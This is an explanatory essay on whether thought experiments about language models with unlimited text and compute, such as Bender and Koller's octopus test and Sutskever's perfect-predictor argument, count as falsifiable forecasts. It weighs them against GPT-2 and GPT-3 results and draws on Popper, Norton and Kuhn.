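# Can thought experiments about unlimited data and compute count as falsifiable forecasts about machine learning?

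## Unlimited-resource thought experiments and what a forecast requires

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. People who argue about what such systems could ever do often use unlimited-resource thought experiments, in which they imagine a model with unlimited text and computing power and reason from there.

Two of these arguments reach opposite conclusions. The first is that no amount of text would teach a model what words mean, because nothing in the text connects the words to the things people use them to talk about. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with the octopus test, in which a clever octopus learns English from messages it intercepts on a telegraph cable. The second is that a model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand the world, because the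 world, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write, produces the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, reasoned this way in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2023): "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) Sutskever said "well" rather than "perfectly", so the perfect predictor is the extreme case of his claim.

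People who make either argument imagine a learner with no practical limits, then conclude that it must still lack something or must by then have it. Nobody can run this experiment. Sutskever told Patel in the same interview that even training text would run out one day. So it is not obvious what a real model could do to support or undermine either argument.

Someone who reads the argument about meaning as a forecast will expect language models to fail at certain tasks however large they grow, and should reconsider if the models succeed. If the argument is only about the word "meaning", it doesn't predict any particular failure, so a model's success is not evidence against it. Confusion arises when people use the argument as a forecast to set expectations, then treat it as a point about the word once the results arrive.

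### Training a language model

Training starts with a large collection of text, the data, which software splits into tokens. The model is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, uses the example "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy". Given those words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, probably "dog", and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this billions of times on other stretches of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next.

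The technical paper on GPT-2, OpenAI's model of February 2019, puts the task as a formula. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given". A system that can compute each factor can assign a probability to any text. It can also generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token and adding it to the end.

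Loss is the average error of these predictions on text that the model did not see in training. Researchers hold this text back because a model that had memorised its data would otherwise look skilful. The usual measure is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 4.61 if it gave 0.01, and zero if it gave 1. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because many words can follow "She opened the" and the best any system can do is give each of them its correct probability.

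Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, explain how to count it. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on its way through the model, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

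$$C\approx 6\times N\times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 the sum is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. (The estimate leaves out one part of the calculation, which typically adds less than a tenth.)

The formula also shows that "unlimited resources" can mean several things. For example, it can mean a model of fixed size trained on an endless supply of new text, or a model of unlimited size trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset. People who argue from the limit do not always say which they mean.

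GPT-2 and GPT-3 became the main real-world cases in these debates partly because they differ mainly in size. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, apart from a change to how some layers use earlier text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
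| Text collected | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and other pages |
| Longest stretch of text it can take in | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text | 35.8 | 20.5 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 117. The growth in data is harder to state. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which reports a discussion among researchers, compares 570 gigabytes for GPT-3 with 40 for GPT-2. But according to Brown and colleagues, the 570 gigabytes cover only the filtered web crawl, which supplied 60% of the training mix, and training used less than half of that crawl. They list no compute figure for GPT-2. Their own model closest to it in size, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 2.38 × 10²¹ operations,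 less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took.

Neither model came close to exhausting the available resources. Radford and colleagues noted that GPT-2's predictions on held-out text were still improving with more training and described web scrapes as a source of "nearly unlimited text". Several participants in the 2021 discussion expected the gains to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. Since each increase in size had brought improvement and no limit was in sight, it was natural to ask what a model could do with unlimited data and compute.

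People test a trained model by giving it a prompt, an opening stretch of text, and reading the continuation. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, often with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt and no further change to the parameters. When people in these debates say a model "passes" or "fails", they usually mean a result of this kind.

### Thought experiments and falsifiable claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023) describes thought experiments as "devices of the imagination" without defining them more tightly. Usually, someone imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was no edge; if it bounces back, something beyond the edge stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. The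 conclusion does not follow, because a space, like a circle, can be finite and have no edge. Later geometry made this clear without any astronomical observation.

Some thought experiments only illustrate an idea, some help to analyse a concept, and some serve as evidence about the world. The last use is contested, but an impossible set-up does not rule it out. Simon Stevin, a sixteenth-century Flemish engineer, imagined a chain draped over a frictionless double slope and asked whether it would slide. If its ends were joined into a loop, a chain that slid would keep sliding for ever, which is impossible, so the chain must stay at rest. No laboratory has a frictionless slope, but the result is still about real weights and slopes. A large part of the dispute over language models is whether a learner with unlimited text is a similarly useful idealisation, a deliberately false simplification that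 still informs us about real systems.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, so a falsifiable claim can still be true. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it to distinguish science from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he was impressed by the contrast between Einstein's theory of relativity and psychoanalysis. Relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the physics of the day made very unlikely, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have shown otherwise. Popper thought psychoanalysis could accommodate any human behaviour and therefore predicted none. He also required that the "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", which stops a theory's defenders from deciding afterwards that an awkward result does not count.

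He accepted that some unfalsifiable ideas were enlightening and that refutation was not simple in practice. A single black swan logically contradicts "all swans are white", but the observer may have mistaken a goose for a swan. Scientists also often keep a theory despite one bad result, sometimes with good reason.

A forecast is a claim made in advance, and some possible observation must count against it. A falsifiable claim need not be made in advance, but some possible observation must contradict it. A dry day does not contradict a forecast of a 90% chance of rain, but it does count against it, and a long run of dry days after such forecasts would discredit the forecaster.

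### Conceptual truths, predictions and dated predictions

A statement about language models may (1) express a conceptual truth, which follows from definitions and logic alone, (2) predict an observation, or (3) predict an observation by a specified date or at a specified scale, such as an amount of compute. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers contain an example of each.

Radford and colleagues give an argument from an ideal limit that needs no experiment. Suppose that the training text includes English sentences followed by their French translations. A model trained on all the text is scored on every token, including those in the French translations. So a model with the best possible predictions everywhere also has the best possible predictions for the translations, although nobody set out to teach it translation. This is true whatever anyone builds, but it doesn't predict how any particular model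 will perform. Radford and colleagues recognised this, and wrote that the difficulty becomes whether one can reach that optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks in this way, but much more slowly than with direct teaching.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it expected performance on tasks such as question answering and translation "to increase further with more compute and data". Later results could have contradicted this prediction, but they supported it. On CoQA, which tests the ability to answer questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any worked examples in its prompt. But the prediction was loose. A rise from 55 to 56 would also have fitted it, and if GPT-3 had shown no gain, a defender could have said that the next model would.

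A forecast that names a scale can be proved wrong at that scale. Brown and colleagues tested a curve that earlier researchers had fitted to the relation between compute and loss, extending it over a further hundredfold increase in compute. The losses stayed close to the curve. If they had levelled off, the test would have shown the amount of compute at which the curve failed. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) apply this standard to the popular expectation that new abilities will appear as models grow. They judge it unfalsifiable in its present form because those who hold it do not specify which abilities will appear, or when.

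A claim about a result can be a forecast even if the result follows necessarily. Rothschild points out that the behaviour of an AI system is in a sense *a priori*, because it follows by calculation from the design, the data and the training procedure. In practice, though, the only way to learn what the system will do is to build it. Similarly, mathematics completely determines the billionth digit of pi, yet a person who has not seen the calculation can guess the digit and be wrong. A claim is not a forecast, however, if it rules out no result that anyone could observe.

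The same argument can fall into different categories depending on how its terms are defined. In a talk at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". If understanding a text means predicting it accurately, a perfect predictor understands by definition and there is nothing to test. If understanding is something more, such as being able to reason correctly about situations that no text describes, the argument about the perfect predictor is a forecast that this ability will come with accurate prediction, and the forecast could be wrong. The argument about meaning can also be read in two ways. If meaning is defined as requiring contact with things outside the text, a model trained on text alone lacks it whatever it writes. Alternatively, a person may hold that, without such contact, the model will make mistakes in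 its writing that no amount of further text would fix.

People who have considered such cases hold three broad views. Some think the cases only illustrate what a word such as "meaning" or "understanding" involves, so no model's performance could refute them. Others think the cases did predict what language models would and would not manage, and that some of those predictions have already failed. A third group thinks that only a measured trend, extended to a scale named in advance, predicts anything. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin come close to this third view.

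## The octopus test and the view that such cases only illustrate a concept

The octopus test is a good case for the view that unlimited-resource thought experiments only illustrate a concept, because one of its inventors defended it in almost those words. Bender and Koller (2020) presented it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, two years after a long argument on Twitter. They objected to colleagues who described language models as "understanding" language or capturing its "meaning". They argued that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" here means that reasoning is supposed to settle the matter without experiments.

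### Form, intent and the meaning relation

"Form" is the observable part of language, such as ink on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. People produce forms with a communicative intent, a purpose that concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window to be open. That something can also be abstract, such as a bank balance.

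Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the two:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. $M$ contains the pair $(e,i)$ whenever a speaker can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. One expression usually belongs to many pairs. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a complaint, a request to shut the window or a compliment to someone who repaired the refrigerator. Understanding an utterance means working out the speaker's intent, which listeners do using the situation and their knowledge of the speaker. An expression also has a conventional, or "standing", meaning that stays the same across its uses, but listeners can interpret this meaning too only by reference to something outside language.

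A language model's training data contain a vast number of members of $E$ but none of $I$. Learning $M$ from them would be like learning French from a French–English dictionary with the English column cut away. In a podcast interview the following year (*Emily M. Bender*, on Gradient Dissent), Bender suggested thinking of text in a language one does not speak, because a model receives "only the sequence of characters".

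The argument depends heavily on its definition of "meaning". Bender and Koller admit that the word is notoriously hard to define and say they chose the most general working definition they could. Someone who thinks a word's meaning is just its pattern of relations to other words would reject their definition, and a model might well learn that pattern from text. Bender and Koller answer that defining meaning by these relations leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people.

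### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He cannot see either island and starts with no English, but he is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After enough listening, he can predict very accurately how B will answer A. He also notices which words appear in similar contexts, though he has never seen the things they name. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

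Whether A notices depends on the subject. Most of the old messages were small talk about daily life, and Bender and Koller accept that O could continue it. Small talk is mainly social, so a reply only has to fit the rest of the conversation.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks B for comments. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't build the catapult and try it. He can look for earlier messages with similar wording, perhaps about mangoes and nails, and send the kind of praise B used to send. A may be satisfied with this reply, but according to the paper, A has then supplied its meaning, because O had nothing in mind when he sent it.

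Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to make a weapon from them. O fails here because a useful answer requires knowing what the words refer to and reasoning inventively about those things.

Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 in the octopus's role. They gave it a short passage in which a man with only sticks asks a survivalist how to escape a bear, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and then run to the store, and in another it was to place the sticks over one's head. They attributed the bad advice to GPT-2's not knowing what the sentences meant. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and it produced seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation with no number.

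### Programs and photographs

Two further cases don't use the octopus story. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training data includes no runs of the code and no sample inputs or outputs. An examiner then asks the model to execute a program and give the result. In the other case, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs. The examiner shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping.

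Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair to the model. They say the interesting part is "what makes them impossible: what's missing from the training data".

To count the jumping dogs, a model needs a link between the word "dog" and part of an image, and the set-up rules out any such link. By contrast, the result of running a Java program is usually text, so whether the code on GitHub contains enough clues to work it out is a factual question about that code. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these. They replied that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, which would give it "partial grounding", or some of the missing connection between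 the text and something outside it.

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the paper and the debate around it, Julian Michael (2020) doubts that the developers would need to do anything special. A typical unit test contains a line such as `assertEquals(f(x), y)`, which checks that the function `f`, applied to `x`, gives `y`. Predicting what follows the comma usually means working out `f(x)`, and nobody needs to tell the model that it is reading a unit test. Michael also suggests that a learner that sees only code may be unable to separate the rules of Java from programmers' habits in choosing what to test. Later experiments on program code examined what such a learner acquires.

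### As much text as the learner wants

None of these cases depends on a shortage of data. Bender and Koller write that "the octopus can observe A and B for as long as he wants". For Java, they allow any type of language model and say that "we can train it" with no time limit. Some people object that there must be enough text in the world by now, but Bender and Koller reply that the amount is irrelevant. In the French example, adding more French text would still provide no English to match it with.

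"Climbing towards NLU" also considers the possibility that O, the octopus, has heard so much that he can always find a suitable reply in his memory. It answers that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This objection assumes that O relies on memory. A person who knows how to add doesn't need a table of every sum, and an octopus who had worked out the rules behind the messages wouldn't need a separate entry for every situation. The two sides disagree about whether text alone would let him work out those rules, and the objection about memory doesn't help to decide that.

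### Why the scenarios look like illustrations

At the conference, people asked whether B had ever heard of bears, whether humans aren't also vague and unhelpful at times, and whether a vague reply from O should count as a failure if B might have sent the same one. Bender answered in the conference's online chat that the point was to "show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", not really to settle whether O could fool A. Michael, who quotes the exchange, concludes that the scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic".

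The difference between a diagnostic test and an illustration is clearest when O gets lucky. Suppose O sends A excellent advice about the bear because B once sent the same words about a wild pig. O would pass the diagnostic test, but the scenario would still work as an illustration, because O relied on an old message while B would have drawn on a lifetime of handling sticks and avoiding animals.

Michael supports this reading by pointing to the order of the argument. Bender and Koller infer that O would fail because he lacks meaning, rather than the reverse. So a critic who thinks that O might cope with the bear has not addressed their reasons for saying that he lacks meaning, which are the definition of $M$ and the contents of his data.

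They also had reason to distrust performance as evidence. People easily read meaning into text, even when they know that simple rules produced it. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot, and A's pleasure at the praise for the catapult is an example. Michael recalls the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, which its designers meant to require common sense. When asked at a 2015 symposium what to conclude if a statistical system passed, Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, said that the challenge would then be "not the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90% on a version of it, and researchers found flaws that made the questions easier than intended. Morgenstern was right in that case, but Michael warns that a sceptic who always gives this answer can ignore any evidence.

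The same caution applies to GPT-2's bad advice. GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, and a likely continuation of a story about a bear need not contain good advice. Michael points out that the octopus's test is fairer, because the octopus learns by predicting B and is then tested on imitating B. GPT-2 may have answered badly only because the prompt was unsuitable, so its answers are weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Bender and Koller's thesis does not depend on them.

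### Arguments, concepts and concessions

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how an imagined case can teach anyone anything. John Norton gives the most deflationary answer. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, and that it justifies its conclusion only as far as the argument would if someone wrote it out plainly. Written out in this way, the octopus test runs roughly as follows:

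1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. O observes only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. So O does not learn meaning. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Some of A's messages call for replies that only someone who has learned their meaning can reliably give.
6. So O will sooner or later fail to give such a reply. (From 4 and 5)

This version of the argument leaves out the islands, the bear and the octopus's loneliness, and is no weaker without them. Norton adds that a thought experiment can yield knowledge of the natural world only if its premises already contain some of that knowledge. Premise 1 is a definition and premise 2 is a stipulation. If premise 3 is a truth of logic, the argument through step 4 is purely conceptual, and no experiment bears on it. Neither the definition nor the story establishes premise 5, which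 is a claim about what it takes to hold a conversation. Reading the octopus test as only an illustration amounts to stopping at step 4.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. Statisticians often infer things they have never observed. In a hidden Markov model, for example, a system moves between unseen states, and each state produces visible outputs with certain probabilities. An analyst can sometimes recover the pattern of the states from the outputs alone. The analyst must still match the recovered states to the real ones, but this takes far less information than learning the whole system. At the conference, the researcher Graham Neubig suggested that a learner might recover meaning from text in a similar way and then need only a little grounding.

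Michael develops this idea with an example about colour. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but has no idea what those six terms refer to. He then follows the cable to the surface, where A shows him. He can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael thinks O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender agreed in the chat that a learner with a "toe hold" could, in principle, combine it with the patterns in language and learn a lot. O did need A's demonstration, so premise 3 holds if learning a relation means learning all of it. But it doesn't follow that he had learned nothing before he surfaced, and the definition of $M$ does not determine how much he still had to learn.

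Norton's account also explains how two thought experiments can contradict each other. One of his examples involves a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass $m$ of air downwards each second at speed $v$, which gives a lift of $mv$. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If the engineer also halves the speed of rotation, the rotor moves a mass of $2m$ each second at speed $v/2$, and the lift is the same as before:

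$$2m\times\frac{v}{2}=mv$$

Repeating this forever gives, in the limit, an infinitely large rotor that holds the helicopter up without turning. But a motionless rotor of ordinary size gives no lift, and repeatedly doubling its size never produces any. Norton says that at least one argument in such a pair must contain a false premise or a bad inference, and that the only remedy is to find it. The octopus and the perfect text predictor are a pair of this kind, unless their defenders mean different things by "understanding". The vividness of the octopus example is not a reason to accept its conclusion.

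The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that thought experiments can teach people something without new data, by exposing a fault in the concepts they already use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers have explained an example from Galileo in this way. Aristotle had taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball. The pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster, but the lighter musket ball should also hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. People had held both ideas without noticing the conflict. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, agrees that thought experiments can expose such faults but replies that plain arguments can too. Russell's paradox, for example, is an argument, and it forced mathematicians to give up their simple conception of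 a set.

On either account, the octopus case helps clarify the word "understand". In people, giving sensible answers and knowing what the words refer to nearly always go together, so we use one word for both. O gives sensible answers without knowing what the words refer to. The difference is clearest if he never makes a mistake, because then he differs from B only in having no contact with the islands. This is the best philosophical support for reading the case as an illustration.

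But Kuhn thought that such lessons were about the world as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that a thought experiment can "disclose nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations". On this view, a concept can be faulty because the world does not behave as its users assumed. If learners trained only on text turned out to do everything with words that people do, Bender and Koller's own concept might need revision.

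Karl Popper accepted imaginary cases as a way to criticise a theory only if every idealisation favours the opponent or is at least one the opponent would accept. Physicists who reason about an ideal heat engine follow this rule, because each simplification makes the engine more efficient than any real one. Someone who believes a real engine could beat the ideal limit therefore cannot object that the simplifications put the engine at a disadvantage.

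The opponent here is the scaler, someone who expects models to come to understand language as they grow and take in more text. By granting unlimited text, Bender and Koller concede the scaler's best case, so they follow Popper's rule exactly on the quantity of data. If their argument had relied on the weaknesses of GPT-2, the scaler could have replied that the next model would be better.

Two other features of their cases are restrictions that a scaler could fairly refuse. O overhears two people who mostly discuss their daily lives, whereas a scaler has in mind a collection that includes physics textbooks, survival manuals and reports of bear attacks. Michael thinks it almost certain that GPT-3's training data included advice on handling wildlife. The Java case excludes sample inputs and outputs, although real collections of code contain them. Refusing these restrictions would not affect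 step 4, because more varied text is still only text. But it would weaken step 6, because the more widely O has read, the harder it is to believe that he has nothing useful to say about the bear.

### Whether the octopus must eventually fail

Bender and Koller go beyond step 4 and write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. At the conference, Monojit Choudhury summarised their claim as the view that some test would always distinguish such a system from one that grasps meaning. Koller agreed and added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner. Neither statement specifies the test or how long "eventually" might be, so the claim is very weak, but both statements are still about what a system will do.

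A defender of the illustrative reading might say that the sensitive test involves objects. If someone handed O a coconut and a mango, he could not tell which was which. Michael points out that this would make the claim trivial, since a language model cannot take in pictures or physical objects. A test with objects also does not fit what Koller said. Communication between A and O consists of messages on a wire, and those are forms.

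The defender might instead treat the predictions as asides that the thesis doesn't need. But this conflicts with the order of inference that Michael noticed. If a lack of meaning implies eventual failure, then a learner that never failed would have learned meaning, and if it had trained on form alone, the thesis would be false. To save the thesis, the defender would have to give up premise 5 and say that a system could converse perfectly forever without understanding anything.

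That position is coherent, and the philosopher John Searle defended it forty years earlier. He imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules but understands none of it. The person's answers cannot refute Searle, however good they are. But Michael distinguishes the octopus test from Searle's room for this reason. Searle grants the machine perfect behaviour and denies that it thinks, while Bender and Koller deny that a learner could reach such behaviour from form alone. Someone who retreats to Searle's position is therefore defending a different claim from Bender and Koller's.

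Bender and Koller came close to this retreat when they discussed translation. Researchers had begun to build systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on examples, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from form. In the next sentence they offered the alternative that accurate translation may not require understanding. That may be true, but this reading turns a result that seemed to count against their thesis into a discovery about translation. Popper wanted the grounds for refutation fixed in advance to prevent this kind of move.

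Bender and Koller also used evidence that a purely conceptual thesis would not need. In reply to people who say that children learn language just by listening, they cite a report of Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German. They also cite a study in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief contact with a live speaker but not from television. They conclude that "we should not expect machines" to learn meaning from form alone either. The studies are good evidence that children need other people to learn language, but television has pictures as well as speech, so the studies do not test learning from form alone. Nor did any of these children have the octopus's unlimited time or statistical ability. Still, the conclusion is an expectation about machines that could turn out to be wrong, which counts against the view that the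 octopus test only illustrates a concept.

Michael tries to preserve the argument's value by changing its subject. He suggests that understanding may show much more in how a system copes with new situations than in whether a particular answer is right. An octopus who understood would respond sensibly to the bear attack even if no earlier message had mentioned a bear. Researchers could then control what a learner sees in training and test it on what they had held back, though Michael admits that it is unclear how to construct such a test. His proposal abandons the view that the octopus only illustrates a concept, because people can observe how a system behaves in new situations.

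Bender and Koller's claim about adding three and five fits the illustrative reading worst. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The definition of $M$ does not prevent a system that has seen only text from writing "eight" after "Three plus five equals", since the completed sentence is itself just a form. The claim is about a specific task and class of systems, and anyone can check it by reading the output. "We would argue" softens it a little, but it is a prediction, and people with access to GPT-3 soon tried it.

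## The view that they were forecasts and that some have failed

If someone says that no language model could do a certain task, however much text and compute it had, a single success proves them wrong. Even a small model's success counts, because a task that a model can do with limited resources can also be done with unlimited resources. A failure shows much less, since the next model might succeed. People who read unlimited-resource arguments as forecasts therefore look for tasks that someone ruled out and check whether a model has since done them.

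Scoring such a claim fairly requires the speaker's exact words, including anything said about resources, and a test with a known date and result. For many claims that people cite as failures, at least one of these is missing.

### Three plus five

The clearest case is Bender and Koller's claim, in their appendix, that completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM". A pure LM is a language model that learns only by predicting text. "Any" sets no limit on size or training data, so the claim covers a model with unlimited resources.

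Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. By then OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text. Brown and colleagues had given it 2,000 addition problems with random numbers below 100, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?". GPT-3 answered all of them correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 76.9% without them. The writer Gwern Branwen also tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 in 2020 and concluded that the model could handle them.

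Brown and colleagues drew their problems at random and counted every answer, so their result avoids a common objection from sceptics, that the tester chose prompts that would make the model succeed. The objection is reasonable when a single answer is printed. A model that picked at random from the numbers one to ten would produce "eight" at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so a tester who kept only the best attempt would usually have a success to show.

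The other common reply is that the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out, since the web must contain many copies of "three plus five equals eight". The claim would still be false, because it was that no pure language model could solve the problem, by memory or otherwise.

Recall does matter to whether GPT-3 could add. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, yet GPT-3, when given worked examples, answered 80.4% correctly. Some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell to 25.5% on four-digit sums and 9.3% on five-digit sums, so it had not learned a method that worked for numbers of any length. A sceptic can fairly say that GPT-3 did not fully understand addition, but the sentence in the appendix is still false.

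### Sticks and a bear

It is harder to score the claim that O, the octopus, could not help A against the bear, however long O had listened. Bender and Koller said GPT-2 gave bad advice because it did not know what the sentences meant.

Sensible advice from GPT-3 would count against that explanation of GPT-2's mistakes, since GPT-3 had no more contact with bears than GPT-2 did. But it would not show that O could advise A, because O has read only what two islanders wrote to each other, while GPT-3 had read a large sample of the web. A direct test would need a model trained only on the islanders' messages, and Bender and Koller don't say how varied those messages are or what a good answer to A would be.

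Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, later argued about how many of the paper's claims had failed. One, who had published a rebuttal in 2020, held that the paper made many falsifiable claims, that models' performance had quickly refuted nearly all of them, and that the paper's defenders had then changed the standard. Another thought the paper was quite wrong but that models' performance had refuted only one of its specific claims, about three plus five.

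The first commenter objected that A's question about the bear has no right answer, because safety guidelines recommend fighting back against one of the two main kinds of bear that attack people in North America and playing dead with the other. The commenter added that language models answer correctly when the question specifies the kind of bear. This may well be true, but it changes the test. If the original question has no right answer, no model could have passed or failed it, so the claim was untestable rather than refuted. The objection is also a little too strong, because a helpful friend could ask A what the bear looks like.

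The same commenter had a better argument about words such as "rope" and "coconut", which Bender and Koller say O cannot connect to anything. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind built Flamingo, a system that answers questions about pictures. DeepMind's researchers took a language model already trained on text, left its parameters unchanged, and trained new connecting parts that fed it information from images. Google's SayCan similarly used an existing language model to propose steps for a robot. If so much of the language model can stay as it was, it must already have learned a good deal about how ropes and coconuts relate to other things. But the connecting parts were trained on pictures paired with text, and that pairing is what Bender and Koller said was missing. Flamingo is good evidence that a learner can get most of what it needs from text and the rest from a little contact with the world,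 but it doesn't show that text alone is enough.

The second commenter expected the paper's claims about Java code and photographs not linked to text to hold, but found both uninteresting because a developer who wants these abilities can provide the missing data. The first commenter called the claim about photographs false, but seems to have been thinking of ordinary image-and-text training, which the original set-up rules out. The second commenter thought the result of the coconut catapult test would depend on what else O had overheard, and doubted that a human child in O's position would do better.

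A third commenter noticed that the first had mixed up two papers. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with other colleagues, which contains neither the octopus nor the prompts. The first commenter had also misremembered the octopus as eavesdropping on chess games, and cited a later chess program as a refutation. Bender and Koller's octopus overhears conversation, so success at chess is irrelevant to their claim.

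The second commenter's count is closer to the evidence. Model performance has clearly refuted the arithmetic claim. The claims about Java and photographs depend on restrictions that ordinary training doesn't follow, and those about the catapult and the bear are too vague to score. A reader who remembers only that "the octopus paper" made predictions and that GPT-3 did well will overcount the refutations.

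### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the technology company Meta, made a riskier claim in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that machines could not become intelligent from text alone, because text contains only a tiny part of what they need to know about the world. For example, if someone pushes a table with an object on it, it is obvious to a person that the object will move too. In the transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he concluded that "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this", and added, "That information is just not present in any text."

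LeCun allowed the machine to be "as powerful as it could be", but he gave it only the text that exists, whereas the octopus test lets O have as much text as he wants. LeCun's claim is also more specific than the one about the bear. It concerns a fact everyone agrees on, so anyone can ask a model the question and tell whether the answer is right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counts the claim as a clear failure. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later", but he does not include an example question or answer. The test is easy to run, and current chatbots answer that the object moves with the table, often adding that it may slide or fall if the push is sudden.

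A defender of LeCun could say that OpenAI designed GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, so its knowledge of tables might have come partly from pictures. An earlier model that worked only with text provides some evidence about what text alone can teach. In June 2022 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, tested a version of GPT-3 on everyday situations (Davis and Marcus 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*). When they told it that someone had put a sack of potatoes on top of a bag of flour, the model continued that the baker would have to move the potatoes first. When they asked how to post an eight-inch china plate with only a five-inch box to hand, its first suggestion was to find a bigger box. But when they replaced the plate with a piece of fabric, which could be folded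 to fit, the model gave a muddled list that included cutting the fabric into a square. None of the prompts involved pushing a table, but the results show that text can teach some facts about physical objects and that this model had not learned them reliably.

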